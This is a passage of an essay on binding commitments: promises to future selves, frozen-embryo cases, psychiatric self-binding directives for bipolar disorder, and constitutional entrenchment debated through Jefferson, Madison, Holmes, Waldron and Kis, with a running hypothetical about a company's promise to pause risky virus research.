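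The usual reply is that people can protect themselves by attaching conditions to their promises, but Bagchi points out that the earlier self has to write those conditions, and someone who has no doubts won't think of any. The promiser also can't add "unless I change my mind", because then she has promised nothing. A company's escape clause has the same limitation. METR proposed one for reckless rivals because it could foresee them, but the later leaders may need one for something nobody foresaw.

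Bagchi argues that a liberal state shouldn't enforce promises purely for their own sake, since that would favour people who value constancy over people who value growth. But Bagchi does not think people may abandon agreements at other people's expense.

Some American courts have gone further and protected a later self from an earlier one. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts case from 2000. A couple having fertility treatment signed forms that gave the wife any frozen embryos if they separated. When they later divorced, she asked for the remaining four and he objected. The court decided that the forms were not a binding agreement between them. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement that forced someone to become a parent against his will. The husband had also signed all but the first form while they were still blank and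 let his wife fill them in, so they were poor evidence of what he had wanted.

Matsumura calls this the "different selves" rationale and argues that it gives no reason to prefer the later self. Having a child was as personal a matter for the husband when he signed as when he went to court. He knew more by the time he went to court, but contract law regularly holds people to decisions they made with incomplete information. In another five years he would know more still. Norma McCorvey, the "Roe" whose 1973 case established a right to abortion in the United States, later came to oppose abortion and asked the courts to reopen the case.

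Matsumura makes a good argument against simply deferring to the latest opinion. In a New Jersey dispute, the court protected a woman's right to reconsider by allowing the embryos to be destroyed, which made any further reconsideration impossible. Waiting can also favor one side. An Iowa court refused to let either spouse use a couple's embryos until both agreed, but the wife was 36 and had a history of fertility problems, so the delay worked against her.

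Perhaps a person owes it to herself to keep to what she decided. Thomas Hobbes thought this was impossible, because someone who is bound only to himself can release himself whenever he likes. The philosopher Paul Schofield replies that the duty may be owed to a future self. On this view, a man who would rather play video games than finish a paper owes it to his future self to finish, because otherwise that self will miss the deadline in two months. He can't release himself from the duty now, because only his future self could do that and he isn't there yet.

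In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab argues instead that people owe such duties to their present selves, and that the duties can bind even though the present self can waive them. In one of Schaab's examples, a painter named Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother laughs at it, and Francis then blames himself. His self-blame would be hard to understand if breaking the duty were enough to cancel it.

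If Schaab is right, a friend who enforces a Ulysses contract can't claim to be collecting a debt owed to the signer's earlier self, because the signer can now cancel that debt. But the friend may doubt that she has cancelled it. Francis did not obviously decide that he owed himself nothing, and a patient who screams at the surgeon has not obviously reconsidered the operation. The friend therefore still has to judge whether the refusal expresses what the signer values. The law often does not allow him to make that judgement. As Schelling noted, an American weight-loss resort could not legally hold a guest who asked to leave, whatever he had signed on arrival.

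### From an earlier self to a predecessor

Northlight's new chief executive and its founder are different people. Suppose they agree about everything important, and both care far more about preventing an epidemic than about profit. The founder's promise to pause might then express the new chief executive's values better than a decision to carry on made under pressure from investors. Even so, the founder would have no right to be obeyed. A woman's neighbour may share her religion and keep its fasts better than she does, but he has no right to lock her kitchen to make her fast. Her own earlier decision to fast has a claim on her because she made it and it concerns her own life.

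Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, doubts that an earlier self may bind a later one however it likes. You may not lock a friend in his room to stop him drinking the night before a road trip, but most people think you may do it to yourself. Sebo argues that if your day self and night self want very different lives, they owe each other fair terms, as housemates do, and may restrain each other only to enforce those terms. They may do so more often than two friends could, because each has to live with what the other does to their shared body. Founders and their successors share a company, which may give them similar reasons to seek fair terms, but it doesn't follow that the founders may dictate those terms because they came first.

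Rothwell rejects the assumption that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. If that is right, a promise that binds successors can be a real commitment, but the successors can still ask why they should keep it. The easiest answer is that they agreed to. A chief executive who read the promise before taking the job, and accepted it as one of the terms, has made a promise too.

The earlier decision-maker's authority over the later one might instead come from the office they both hold. When a chief executive signs a ten-year lease, the next one inherits it, because the job's obligations come with its powers. But those powers usually include undoing what predecessors did, so such a promise binds successors only as far as the rules of the office allow. Countries face a similar problem when a constitution binds generations who never voted for it.

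The last possibility is that the new chief executive has a duty to people outside the company. If the Russian had promised the land to the peasants, they could have held him to it even if his ideals changed, and only they could have released him. Northlight may likewise have made its promise to the public. Or the new chief executive may have a duty not to expose people to a dangerous virus, even if the founders had promised nothing. Their document would then be useful mainly as evidence of what they thought the duty required. New data showing that the virus test was badly designed would matter a great deal, because the public might never have been in the danger the founders feared. It would make no difference that the new chief executive had not signed the promise.

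## Psychiatric directives that override a later refusal

In psychiatry, unlike at Northlight, the earlier and later decision-makers are the same person, sometimes only weeks apart, and that person may have lived through the same crisis many times. This should make a Ulysses contract easier to justify here than almost anywhere else, but very few countries have laws that provide for one.

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a 48-year-old former electrician, P, who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When manic, he has confronted crack dealers and let strangers into his home, and during one episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. His family notice the early signs and tell his doctors, but at that stage he refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so he doesn't meet the usual conditions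 for compulsion. By the time he meets them, he has done most of the damage. For three years he has asked, while well, for doctors to detain him at the start of an episode, "even if I seem to still have some control", although he hates detention and expects it to be harrowing.

P is asking for a self-binding directive, the psychiatric form of a Ulysses contract. Gergel and Owen propose that it should work as follows:

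1. P writes the directive while well, with a clinician who knows his history. The clinician checks that nobody is putting pressure on him and that he has decision-making capacity, which means that he can understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. The clinician must also recommend the treatment, on the evidence of earlier episodes.
2. P lists the signs that an episode is starting. His include fast speech, irritability, grandiose ideas, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He can also say how many of them must appear.
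3. When they appear, his clinical team offers him the agreed treatment. If he refuses, assessors examine his capacity immediately, using what he has written about how he behaves when he loses it.
4. If they find that he lacks capacity, doctors detain and treat him as the directive recommends, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees the treatment in the usual way.
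5. P can revoke or revise the directive whenever he has capacity, and only then. He can also describe the signs that he has recovered, which should influence the doctors without binding them.

The signs on P's list lead only to an assessment. The trigger for compulsory treatment is the finding that he has lost capacity.

Other documents about P's future care would not do what he wants. He could refuse a particular drug in an ordinary advance directive, which he could sign alone. He could also agree a joint crisis plan with his team, perhaps for a nurse to visit daily and offer him a hospital bed, but he could still send the nurse away. As Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a self-binding directive differs from both because the patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot withdraw that agreement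 in the circumstances it covers. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025), Swiss doctors need not follow an ordinary directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's current wishes. That exception would make P's directive useless, because he is writing it to overrule the wishes he will have when his doctors need to use it.

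### The debate since the 1970s

Psychiatrists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether a directive should override a patient's later refusal. In 1975, Stone and Stromberg proposed what became known as the "thank you" theory, which holds that forced treatment is justified if the patient needed it, lacked capacity at the time, and approves of it after regaining capacity. Schelling's doubts about how much later thanks prove apply here too, but a patient with a directive has also asked for the treatment in advance.

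By the early 1980s, some supporters of Ulysses contracts were arguing that it was paternalistic to stop patients from making them. Rebecca Dresser, the legal scholar who disagreed with Dworkin about dementia, worried at the time that doctors might detain people unnecessarily, because nobody can predict accurately how a crisis will develop, and that physically enforcing a contract requires state power.

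Much of the demand for self-binding directives in the Netherlands came from patients. After reforms in 1994, service-user organisations thought it had become too hard to get compulsory treatment before there was an immediate danger, and Dutch law has provided for the directives since 2008. The United Nations committee on the rights of people with disabilities supports planning ahead, but it rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

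*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the ethics of these directives. Thirty-eight gave the patient's autonomy as a reason for them, and 26 gave it as a reason against. The review suggests that both can be right, because people mean different things by autonomy. If doctors override P's refusal, they stop him from doing what he wants today but help him live as he has planned to. On this view, before he signs, P has to decide which matters more to him.

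### Whether the patient must have lost capacity

P can hardly make that choice without knowing whether the directive will apply while he still has capacity. The 2023 review calls a directive capacity-insensitive if it would apply then, and capacity-sensitive if it overrides a refusal only when he lacks capacity. Many earlier definitions did not specify which kind was meant, so people on opposite sides of the debate were sometimes discussing different kinds of directive.

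A capacity-insensitive directive has the advantage of allowing early treatment, since doctors can begin once they see that the signs have appeared. P seems to want something close to this when he asks to be admitted even if he still appears to have some control. The philosopher John Davis defends enforcing a contract against someone who is competent to refuse, on the grounds that the wishes the person has when well dominate over his life as a whole. Spellecy (2002), in *Ulysses Contracts*, relies on the theory of plans that Verbeek applied to the man walking home past the bar. Spellecy argues that if it is rational for a patient to plan in this way, people who enforce the plan are respecting his wishes and are not being paternalistic.

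The risk is that doctors will lock up someone who has simply changed her mind. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, and a "basic rejecting attitude". A woman who had come into some money and was celebrating with friends might show two signs in an evening. If she then objected to going to hospital, someone could count that as a "basic rejecting attitude" too.

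Critics also compare such directives to a contract to sell oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill thought such a contract void because it gives up the freedom that is supposed to make it binding. The comparison seems exaggerated for a directive that authorizes six weeks in hospital, but it has some force against any document that a competent person cannot revoke.

Gergel and Owen avoid this objection by letting P revoke the directive whenever he has capacity. The drawback is that he may pass the assessment while his illness is getting worse, and end up back on the street. They think a good directive would make this less likely. Assessors often concentrate on how a patient reasons at the time, and people with mania may reason well. But they tend to lose insight, the awareness that they are ill, and appreciation, the ability to apply to themselves what they understand in the abstract. P might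 explain perfectly well what mania does to people, yet be certain that he doesn't have it. An assessor who had never met him could easily miss this, but would know what to look for after reading P's own account of his earlier episodes.

One study that Gergel and Owen cite found impaired capacity in 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. That is reassuring about patients already in hospital, but P wants help much earlier, and the figure doesn't show how many people have lost capacity when they first start talking too fast. Gergel and Owen acknowledge that capacity usually fades gradually and that it can be hard to determine exactly when it is lost. Under their model, P will have to go without the early admission he wanted if he can still weigh the decision, which seems fair because he keeps the right to change his mind.

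The model also depends on assessors not treating P's disagreement with the directive as proof that he is ill. Every patient whose directive needs enforcing disagrees with it at the time, so disagreement cannot show which patients have lost capacity. Suppose P decides, after two quiet years, that his last stay in hospital did him more harm than the episode would have done. He starts speaking quickly during an argument with his brother, his team offers him a bed, and he refuses. If he can describe the risks, accept that they apply to him and explain why he now weighs them differently, he has capacity, even if his doctors think he is being unwise. Gergel and Owen allow assessors to treat a sudden departure from a patient's lifelong values as evidence of illness. This is reasonable as long as the assessor then asks for an explanation and listens to the answer. Franklin-Hall's condition would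 also favour the later P here, because he is answerable for the change.

### What patients and professionals think

The largest survey of patients' views is an online questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. About 5.6 per cent of recipients, including carers, completed it. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 10 per cent thought it was a bad one and 13 per cent were undecided.

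The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, 7 per cent ambivalent and 12 per cent against. Support looks higher here partly because fewer than a third of the undecided gave a usable explanation, compared with nearly two-thirds of the supporters.

Among the supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as lower risk, the usual argument for these directives. Of the 65 opponents, 40 per cent said that their thinking was still valid when they were unwell, and the same proportion saw overriding it as a threat to their autonomy or rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and thought depression far more destructive, but did not expect to convince a psychiatrist of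 this. About half of the opponents raised practical problems, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document.

The survey question may have made support look stronger than it is. Respondents were told that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, then asked whether doctors should respect someone's "advance care plan" if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, with no mention of detention. At least one opponent worried about a patient whose plan was to stay at home when hospital would be safer, almost the opposite of P's case. The survey is good evidence that most respondents want decisions they make while well to prevail, but weaker evidence that they want doctors to detain them. People who answer a charity's email may also not be typical.

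Potthoff and colleagues ran a much smaller study in Germany, but they asked about involuntary treatment directly. They interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and held a group discussion with five researchers in ethics and law. Most participants thought the benefits would outweigh the risks if there were proper safeguards. Patients and relatives tended to regard early admission as help, even when it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication.

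One professional also feared that a relative would produce the directive in the middle of a family quarrel and announce that it was time to use it. In the group discussion, researchers worried that doctors might follow the document without thinking, or feel bound by it even if the patient's liver results had changed since he wrote it. Gergel and Owen's exception for new clinical information would cover such a change. German law had no explicit provision for self-binding directives, so the participants were judging a kind of document none of them had used.

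### The Dutch law and an English case

Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people in the Netherlands who had used them: seven patients with a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Patients said a directive gave them more control and, in some cases, made compulsory care feel less humiliating. Some participants thought directives could reduce compulsion, because patients reminded of what they wrote may accept treatment voluntarily.

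Hardly anyone raised the philosophers' worries about changes of mind or expired consent, and the researchers suggest that they do not apply in practice. That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers found the patients through professionals who worked with directives, so anyone who had refused to write one, or had withdrawn one, was unlikely to take part.

The practical complaints are more informative. One patient's sister told the clinical team that the patient was becoming ill. The team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. Another patient's directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward didn't learn of it for a week. A nurse practitioner expected a court to authorise treatment within three days, since everyone, including the court, agreed that it was urgent,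 but the authorisation did not arrive in time. A crisis can develop within days, so a directive that has to wait for a slow court may be of little use.

This helps to explain why so few Dutch patients have written directives since 2008. Berghmans and van der Zanden warned in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules threatened the power the law was meant to give patients. A new law on compulsory care replaced the old one in 2020, but the procedure remained long and complicated. The new law also covers compulsory care in general, which is allowed only if it is proportionate, effective and the only way to remove serious harm, according to dwangindezorg.nl's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*

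The Dutch government has since proposed changes. MIND (2025), a Dutch mental health organisation, dates the public consultation on the bill to 21 March 2025. Ministers accept in the explanatory memorandum (*Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, internetconsultatie.nl) an evaluation's finding that the law is complex and hard to carry out. They add that careful procedures sometimes turn into a checklist and take up time staff could spend with patients. The self-binding declaration is one of the instruments they want to adjust. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster route, in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

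England and Wales have no law that specifically supports self-binding, but Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, report what they believe is the first case study of someone using a directive in a crisis. Jessica, a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote hers as part of a project in south-east London. Her team postponed a drafting meeting because she was depressed, and she finished the document in August 2021, after recovering.

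When Jessica later started to become manic, she agreed with what she had written. As the episode got worse she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed and her present wishes should count instead. This was partly true, and the document would have had little authority if she had lacked capacity when she wrote it. But hers was a factual objection that clinicians could check. The document included a consultant psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and her own note that her thinking had cleared. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later, when she was well, she said that professionals should follow the wishes she expressed when well, though she now wanted the police to attend only if necessary.

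Jessica's case shows that a patient can ask for compulsion, object to it and then approve of it, as supporters of these directives hope. But it doesn't show that the directive made much difference. She dealt with at least 13 professionals on the way to hospital, and only two of them used the directive, both from a team that included members of the project. She might well have been detained without it. The researchers also chose her case from a larger group, and she was keen to tell her story.

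A new Mental Health Act for England and Wales became law on 18 December 2025 (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Under its part headed *Help and information for patients*, health bodies must arrange to tell people about advance choice documents and help them write one. These are statements, made with capacity, about matters such as possible detention or hospital treatment. A person could use one to ask for early admission, but Stephenson and colleagues say such a request should inform decision-makers without binding them. The provision was not in force when the Act passed, and NHS Providers expects the whole Act to take eight to ten years to phase in (*The Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026).

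No trial seems to have tested whether self-binding directives leave patients better off. In trials of ordinary crisis plans, fewer compulsory admissions usually count as a success, which would be the wrong measure for P, who wants one. Much of the research also comes from a fairly small network of supporters. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced that researchers there and in London, Berlin and Amsterdam had concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. They may be right, but the interviews and the single case are not enough to show it.

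### The objection from borderline personality disorder

P and Jessica have episodes of mania, which usually take away capacity and then end. People with borderline personality disorder have intense, rapidly changing emotions and commit impulsive acts, often including self-harm, but they generally keep their capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses patients in Sweden who come to an emergency unit and ask doctors to detain them. They refuse voluntary admission because they fear that they would leave and hurt themselves. Swedish mental health law doesn't provide for detention at a patient's request, but most psychiatrists in two earlier studies by the same team recognised the practice.

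Lundahl and colleagues argue that compulsion requires good reason to believe that the patient lacks capacity and that the treatment will help, and that neither requirement is met here. These patients can usually reason clearly and respond to argument even in a crisis, and fearing a future impulse does not show that someone will be unable to decide when it comes. Clinical guidelines advise against long stays and compulsory care for them. There is no evidence that admission protects them from suicide, and it may make matters worse. If doctors take over whenever a patient feels unsafe, she has fewer chances to learn that she can get through a crisis, and she may learn that threatening suicide is the way to get help.

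They also doubt that doctors can justify detention by appealing to what the patient "really" wants. Doctors may call the wish to be safe authentic merely because it has better consequences, in which case "the tail of consequence wags the dog of authenticity". This concern applies to mania too. Jessica considers her well self the real one, but the survey respondent who enjoyed mania might not think the same of their own.

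Some psychiatrists reply that a suicidal crisis may partly impair capacity, and that doctors should try to gain time. Lundahl and colleagues find no evidence that patients benefit when doctors declare them incapable for this reason. A more promising reply starts from their concession that nobody knows whether the harms they describe follow from a very short detention, such as one lasting until the next morning. A patient who had asked for one night in hospital during several earlier crises, and had coped better afterwards each time, would have some evidence that a night in hospital helps her.

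A diagnosis also describes a group of people, whereas capacity concerns one person and one decision. In the UK survey, 49 of the 565 people who explained their views also reported emotionally unstable (borderline) personality disorder. A ban by diagnosis might exclude them even from directives about mania. Gergel and Owen would rely on the clinician to notice bad reasons for wanting a directive and to approve only treatment that past episodes support. That would probably rule out most of the requests that Lundahl and colleagues describe. Their objection seems strong against detaining these patients routinely or for long, but it doesn't show that every such agreement would be wrong.

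### Who should judge the patient

In all these cases, much depends on who makes the assessment. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (2024) summarises a Swedish study by Lundahl's team, which found that the use of compulsion in borderline personality disorder depended on the individual psychiatrist's judgement and values rather than on clinical or legal guidelines. If the same is true of directives, two patients who wrote the same words could get opposite results depending on which psychiatrist assessed them.

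Gergel and Owen give the leading role to the patient's own clinicians, who know his history. But the psychiatrist who helped P write his directive may also want to see it work. Participants in the German study suggested having a second, independent psychiatrist assess capacity, and English law already requires two doctors and a specially approved professional, often a social worker, to agree before anyone is detained. Gergel and Owen are wary of giving relatives a formal role, because relatives may pressure the patient or become the target of his anger during an episode. But the Dutch sister saw what the team had missed, which is a reason to hear relatives as well, even if they have no vote.

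P cannot resolve the conflict between his directive and his refusal on his own. When he wrote the directive, he knew what his past episodes had been like but not what this one would be like. He now knows how he feels but may be unable to see that he is ill. Holding him to the directive is fair largely because an assessor with no stake in the answer has examined him and could have decided in his favour. If the assessor always confirmed the directive, it would in effect be capacity-insensitive, binding him even when he had the capacity to refuse.

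Northlight's new chief executive would pass any such assessment. Someone who can explain the virus test, its faults and the danger of being wrong about them has decision-making capacity, and under Gergel and Owen's model would be free to revoke the promise. Psychiatry therefore gives the directors no reason to ignore the chief executive merely for disagreeing with the founders. The directors may suspect that commercial pressure has distorted the chief executive's judgement, but they have no established test for that and no record of twenty earlier episodes to consult. They may also be under the same pressure, which is a reason to use an assessor from outside the company.

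## Constitutions and the generations they bind

Northlight's new leaders are not ill, and they never made the promise that the directors might hold them to. Citizens living under an old constitution are in much the same position. The United States Constitution took effect in 1789, and everyone who had a say in it died long ago. Amending it normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a clear majority of living Americans can want a change and not get it. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment. One defense of it claims that the American people, like Ulysses, tied themselves up.

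### From a king to a people

The comparison goes back at least to the *Political Treatise*, which the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza left unfinished when he died in 1677. Elster quotes the passage at the start of a chapter on constitutions. Spinoza argued that a king could have absolute authority and still be unable to repeal the fundamental laws. Those laws are the king's own permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks them are obeying him, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up. Kings do something similar when they tell their judges to favour nobody, not even the king. Spinoza also has Ulysses thank his men afterwards, which Homer does not mention.

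Spinoza's king gives both the standing order and the foolish one, so he is binding himself. It is less clear that he can bind his son. Elster extended the idea to whole electorates in a short passage of his 1979 book. He thought policy would zigzag if citizens could recall their representatives at any moment, so they might hold elections at fixed intervals to guard against their own impulsiveness. But he also noticed that each generation would like to bind the next while staying free of the last. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by earlier ones and no right to bind their own successors.

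### Jefferson and Madison on the rights of the dead

Jefferson had reached a similar view long before in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), written when he was the American minister in Paris and the French were drafting a constitution. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright. He argued that a man's land stops being his when he dies, so he has no natural right to leave it burdened with debts. If he had, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs do often pay a dead man's debts, but only because the laws of their society require it. Jefferson thought two generations were like two independent nations, because no higher society could make such a law for them.

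Thomas Jefferson used a French mortality table to work out how long one generation's decisions could bind the next. He calculated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after that period, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

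The population in his example is stable, so once half of the original adults have died, people who came of age later make up half of the adult population. A law therefore expires when the people who could have voted on it stop being a majority. Just before that, nearly half of all adults live under a law they had no say in.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal whatever it dislikes. He thought the power to repeal was no substitute, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A bad law can survive for years because its opponents never manage to bring it to a vote.

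Jefferson proposed that constitutions and laws expire every 19 years. Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), thought the idea was a great one but doubted that it would work. He argued that a constitution that expired so often would never earn the respect that comes with age. Each revision would stir up factions, and if they failed to agree in time, the country might have no government at all. If ordinary laws expired too, so would the property rights that depended on them, and property would lose value as the date approached.

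Madison also thought that the living owe the dead something. They inherit land that earlier people drained, planted and built on, and these improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". Repelling an invader also benefits people not yet born, so it seems fair that they should help to repay money borrowed for that purpose, even after 19 years. But Madison thought the living should not owe more than they had received.

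Jefferson assumed that a majority may bind a minority for 19 years. Madison answered that majority rule is not a law of nature. People must first agree to it, and in strict theory that agreement must be unanimous. Someone who turns 21 later did not take part in that agreement, so either she accepts the rule tacitly or the country needs another unanimous vote. If tacit acceptance can justify majority rule, it could also justify an old constitution.

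Madison was willing to infer acceptance when nobody openly dissents. This seems too generous, because the obstacles Jefferson listed also keep people quiet. A citizen who never campaigns for an amendment may approve of the constitution, or she may have concluded that too few states would ratify one.

Ronald Dworkin, who sided with Mr Amato's earlier self, offered another answer to Jefferson. He argued that a citizen shares in what her country does even if she voted against it, as every member of a team shares in its defeat. On this view, a nation is one agent that lasts for centuries and can bind itself. The comparison may explain why Americans today should feel some responsibility for what their country did in 1850, but it doesn't explain why an earlier generation should make decisions for a later one.

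In a company, Jefferson's principle would let a promise lapse within a few years, once most of the leaders who could have voted on it had left. Madison's point about improvements is more helpful to Northlight's founders. If good researchers joined because of the promise to pause, and regulators trusted the company because of it, the new leaders are benefiting from that promise and would owe something in return, though Madison himself would limit how much.

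### How rules can give later people more power

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises the answer. Individuals cannot decide anything together until they have a common procedure for deciding, and they cannot use that procedure if it is always open to dispute. Founders who make this procedure hard to change therefore help later generations to act.

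Suppose a hundred villagers want to dig a well. Forty prefer the north field, 35 the east and 25 the south. Those 25 all prefer the east to the north. The north wins if the village picks the field with the most votes, but the east wins a run-off between the top two by 60 votes to 40. The village has no collective choice until it settles on a voting rule, and if the losers can reopen the choice of rule after every vote, it may never dig the well.

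Holmes compares constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts what people can say but also makes it possible for them to say anything. This is a good reply to Jefferson, because if generations were independent, each would have to start by deciding how to decide. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes (2012) later used the same idea against the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses could order his crew to tie him up because he was already their captain and they obeyed him, whereas farmers scattered along the Atlantic coast had no agreed way of reaching decisions and so could not give such an order.

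However, the argument justifies only part of what most constitutions contain. It shows that the villagers need some fixed way of voting, but not that the people who chose it may also forbid digging in the south field for ever.

### Waldron's objections

Jeremy Waldron, who imagined the drinker with the sick baby, makes a similar point in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). As Kis reports the argument, Waldron thinks Holmes is discussing the choice of a procedure, which is different from precommitment. People who choose a procedure accept whatever it produces, whereas people who precommit are trying to prevent a particular decision. Constitutions do that mainly through lists of rights, which judges enforce by striking down conflicting laws, a power called judicial review.

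Imagine a country whose 1950 constitution guarantees freedom of expression. In 2030, after two years of hearings, its parliament votes by a clear majority to limit spending on election advertising, and the supreme court strikes the law down. If the country resembles Ulysses, the citizens of 1950 foresaw that their successors would be tempted to silence people, and told the judges to stop them.

Waldron's main objection is that the members of parliament in 2030 have thought hard about free speech and reached a different conclusion from their predecessors, or from the judges. They are not in a frenzy, and people often disagree in good faith about such questions. Ulysses is one man, so he can say that his calm decision is the real one, but a country contains many people with different opinions, and between 1950 and 2030 only the number of people holding each opinion has changed. Waldron sees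 no reason to treat the earlier majority's view as the nation's real will and the later majority's as irrational.

He accepts that countries sometimes panic. In the week after a terrorist attack, a parliament might vote to lock up a whole minority. But panics are short, so a compulsory delay before such a law took effect could deal with them, and ordinary majorities would keep the final say.

Waldron also points out that the crew had a precise order. The judges have only the words "freedom of expression", and the people who wrote them in 1950 may never have thought about advertising budgets. The judges must decide for themselves what the words require, and they may split five to four. So the citizens of 2030 are obeying the opinion of five judges rather than their predecessors' decision.

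These objections rest on a view about respect. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, argues that recognising someone as a holder of rights expresses some confidence in her capacity for moral thought. It would then be odd to assume that people will oppress everyone else once they have a majority, an assumption Waldron calls the "predatory view of human nature".

Even a popular vote for the constitution would not satisfy Waldron. González-Ricoy (2013), who defends theories of precommitment, reports in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* that Waldron replies that people can adopt an undemocratic policy democratically. If a nation voted to install a dictator, the dictatorship would still be undemocratic.

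Some defenders of judicial review accept that judges do more than carry out orders. *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends* (2005) answers Waldron with a "living tree" or "common law" view of charters of rights, on which their meaning can grow as judges decide new cases. This view is probably closer to what courts do, but it also makes a constitution less like Ulysses' order, which his crew followed without reinterpreting it.

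### Kis's reply

Kis accepts that citizens disagree in good faith and that judges have to interpret the constitution, but still thinks constitutional binding can be justified. He is even willing to assume that citizens are public-spirited, as long as the same is assumed of officials.

As Kis describes the Ulysses model, binding makes sense because Ulysses thinks more clearly when he binds himself than he will later. Kis calls this cognitive asymmetry. Ulysses also stays in charge of his own life, because the crew do exactly what he told them. Kis thinks both features are specific to this example and that other things can take their place in other cases of binding.

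One procedure may be likelier than another to reach correct decisions, even if everyone is calm and rational throughout. Kis calls this epistemic asymmetry. It gives people a reason to commit themselves to the better procedure, because that procedure will block some mistakes, though they can't tell in advance which ones. An honest teacher might agree not to mark her own daughter's exam for the same reason. Ulysses kept control by giving exact instructions, but a people may do so by removing officials or overruling them afterwards.

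Kis first applies this to elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. A theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet seems to suggest that referendums would be more reliable. If each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

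But Condorcet's theorem works only if each voter's 55 per cent chance of being right stays fixed as the group grows, and Kis argues that it won't. In an electorate of millions, a single vote almost never decides anything, so each voter has little reason to study the question. Random errors would cancel out, but ignorance often leads people to make the same mistake. Taxpayers who don't notice some of the taxes they pay, for example, will think public services cost less than they do and ask for too many. If shared mistakes lowered each voter's chance to 45 per cent, adding voters would make the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 1,001 voters would almost certainly be wrong.

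Members of parliament have the time and money to study a question, and each member's vote is much more likely to affect the outcome than an ordinary citizen's. They can hold a structured debate, which millions of people cannot. They also need votes from people unlike themselves, so they have a motive to find out what those people want. Citizens who know this can reasonably agree to let a parliament decide, even though, unlike Ulysses, they don't expect to lose their reason.

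Parliaments also pose a problem for Waldron's objections. Representatives are a tiny group, they may disagree with most citizens, and they vote as they think best. Jean-Jacques Rousseau concluded that a people who let representatives make their laws had enslaved themselves. Waldron doesn't want to say that, but Kis thinks his arguments against judges lead to the same conclusion. In Kis's view, representative government escapes this conclusion because voters can throw the representatives out.

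Kis considers whether this control is necessary. One vote almost never changes a result, so perhaps it is enough that the laws treat everyone as equals. He answers by imagining a machine that counts the ballots and sometimes, at random, swaps every yes and no. It treats all voters alike, but they would still be right to feel insulted. People want the result to respond to what they decided, even if each has only a tiny effect on it.

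The need to win elections can also produce bad decisions, even when a party's leaders are neither greedy nor frightened. A party may vote for a popular measure that it believes wrongs a minority, because it expects the rival party to do more harm in office. Kis thinks that giving in to mistaken voters is sometimes permissible, but that someone whose rights are violated as a result has a very serious complaint. Judges don't have to win elections, and a single person can bring a case before them, however unpopular she is. They have to hear her arguments, and courts have stricter standards of reasoning than parliamentary debates do.

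The judges remain under a looser kind of control. If opposition to a ruling is broad and lasting, the legislature can amend the constitution, which Kis wants to be difficult but possible. More often, the legislature can revise the law to meet the judges' concerns, pass it again and see whether they have changed their minds.

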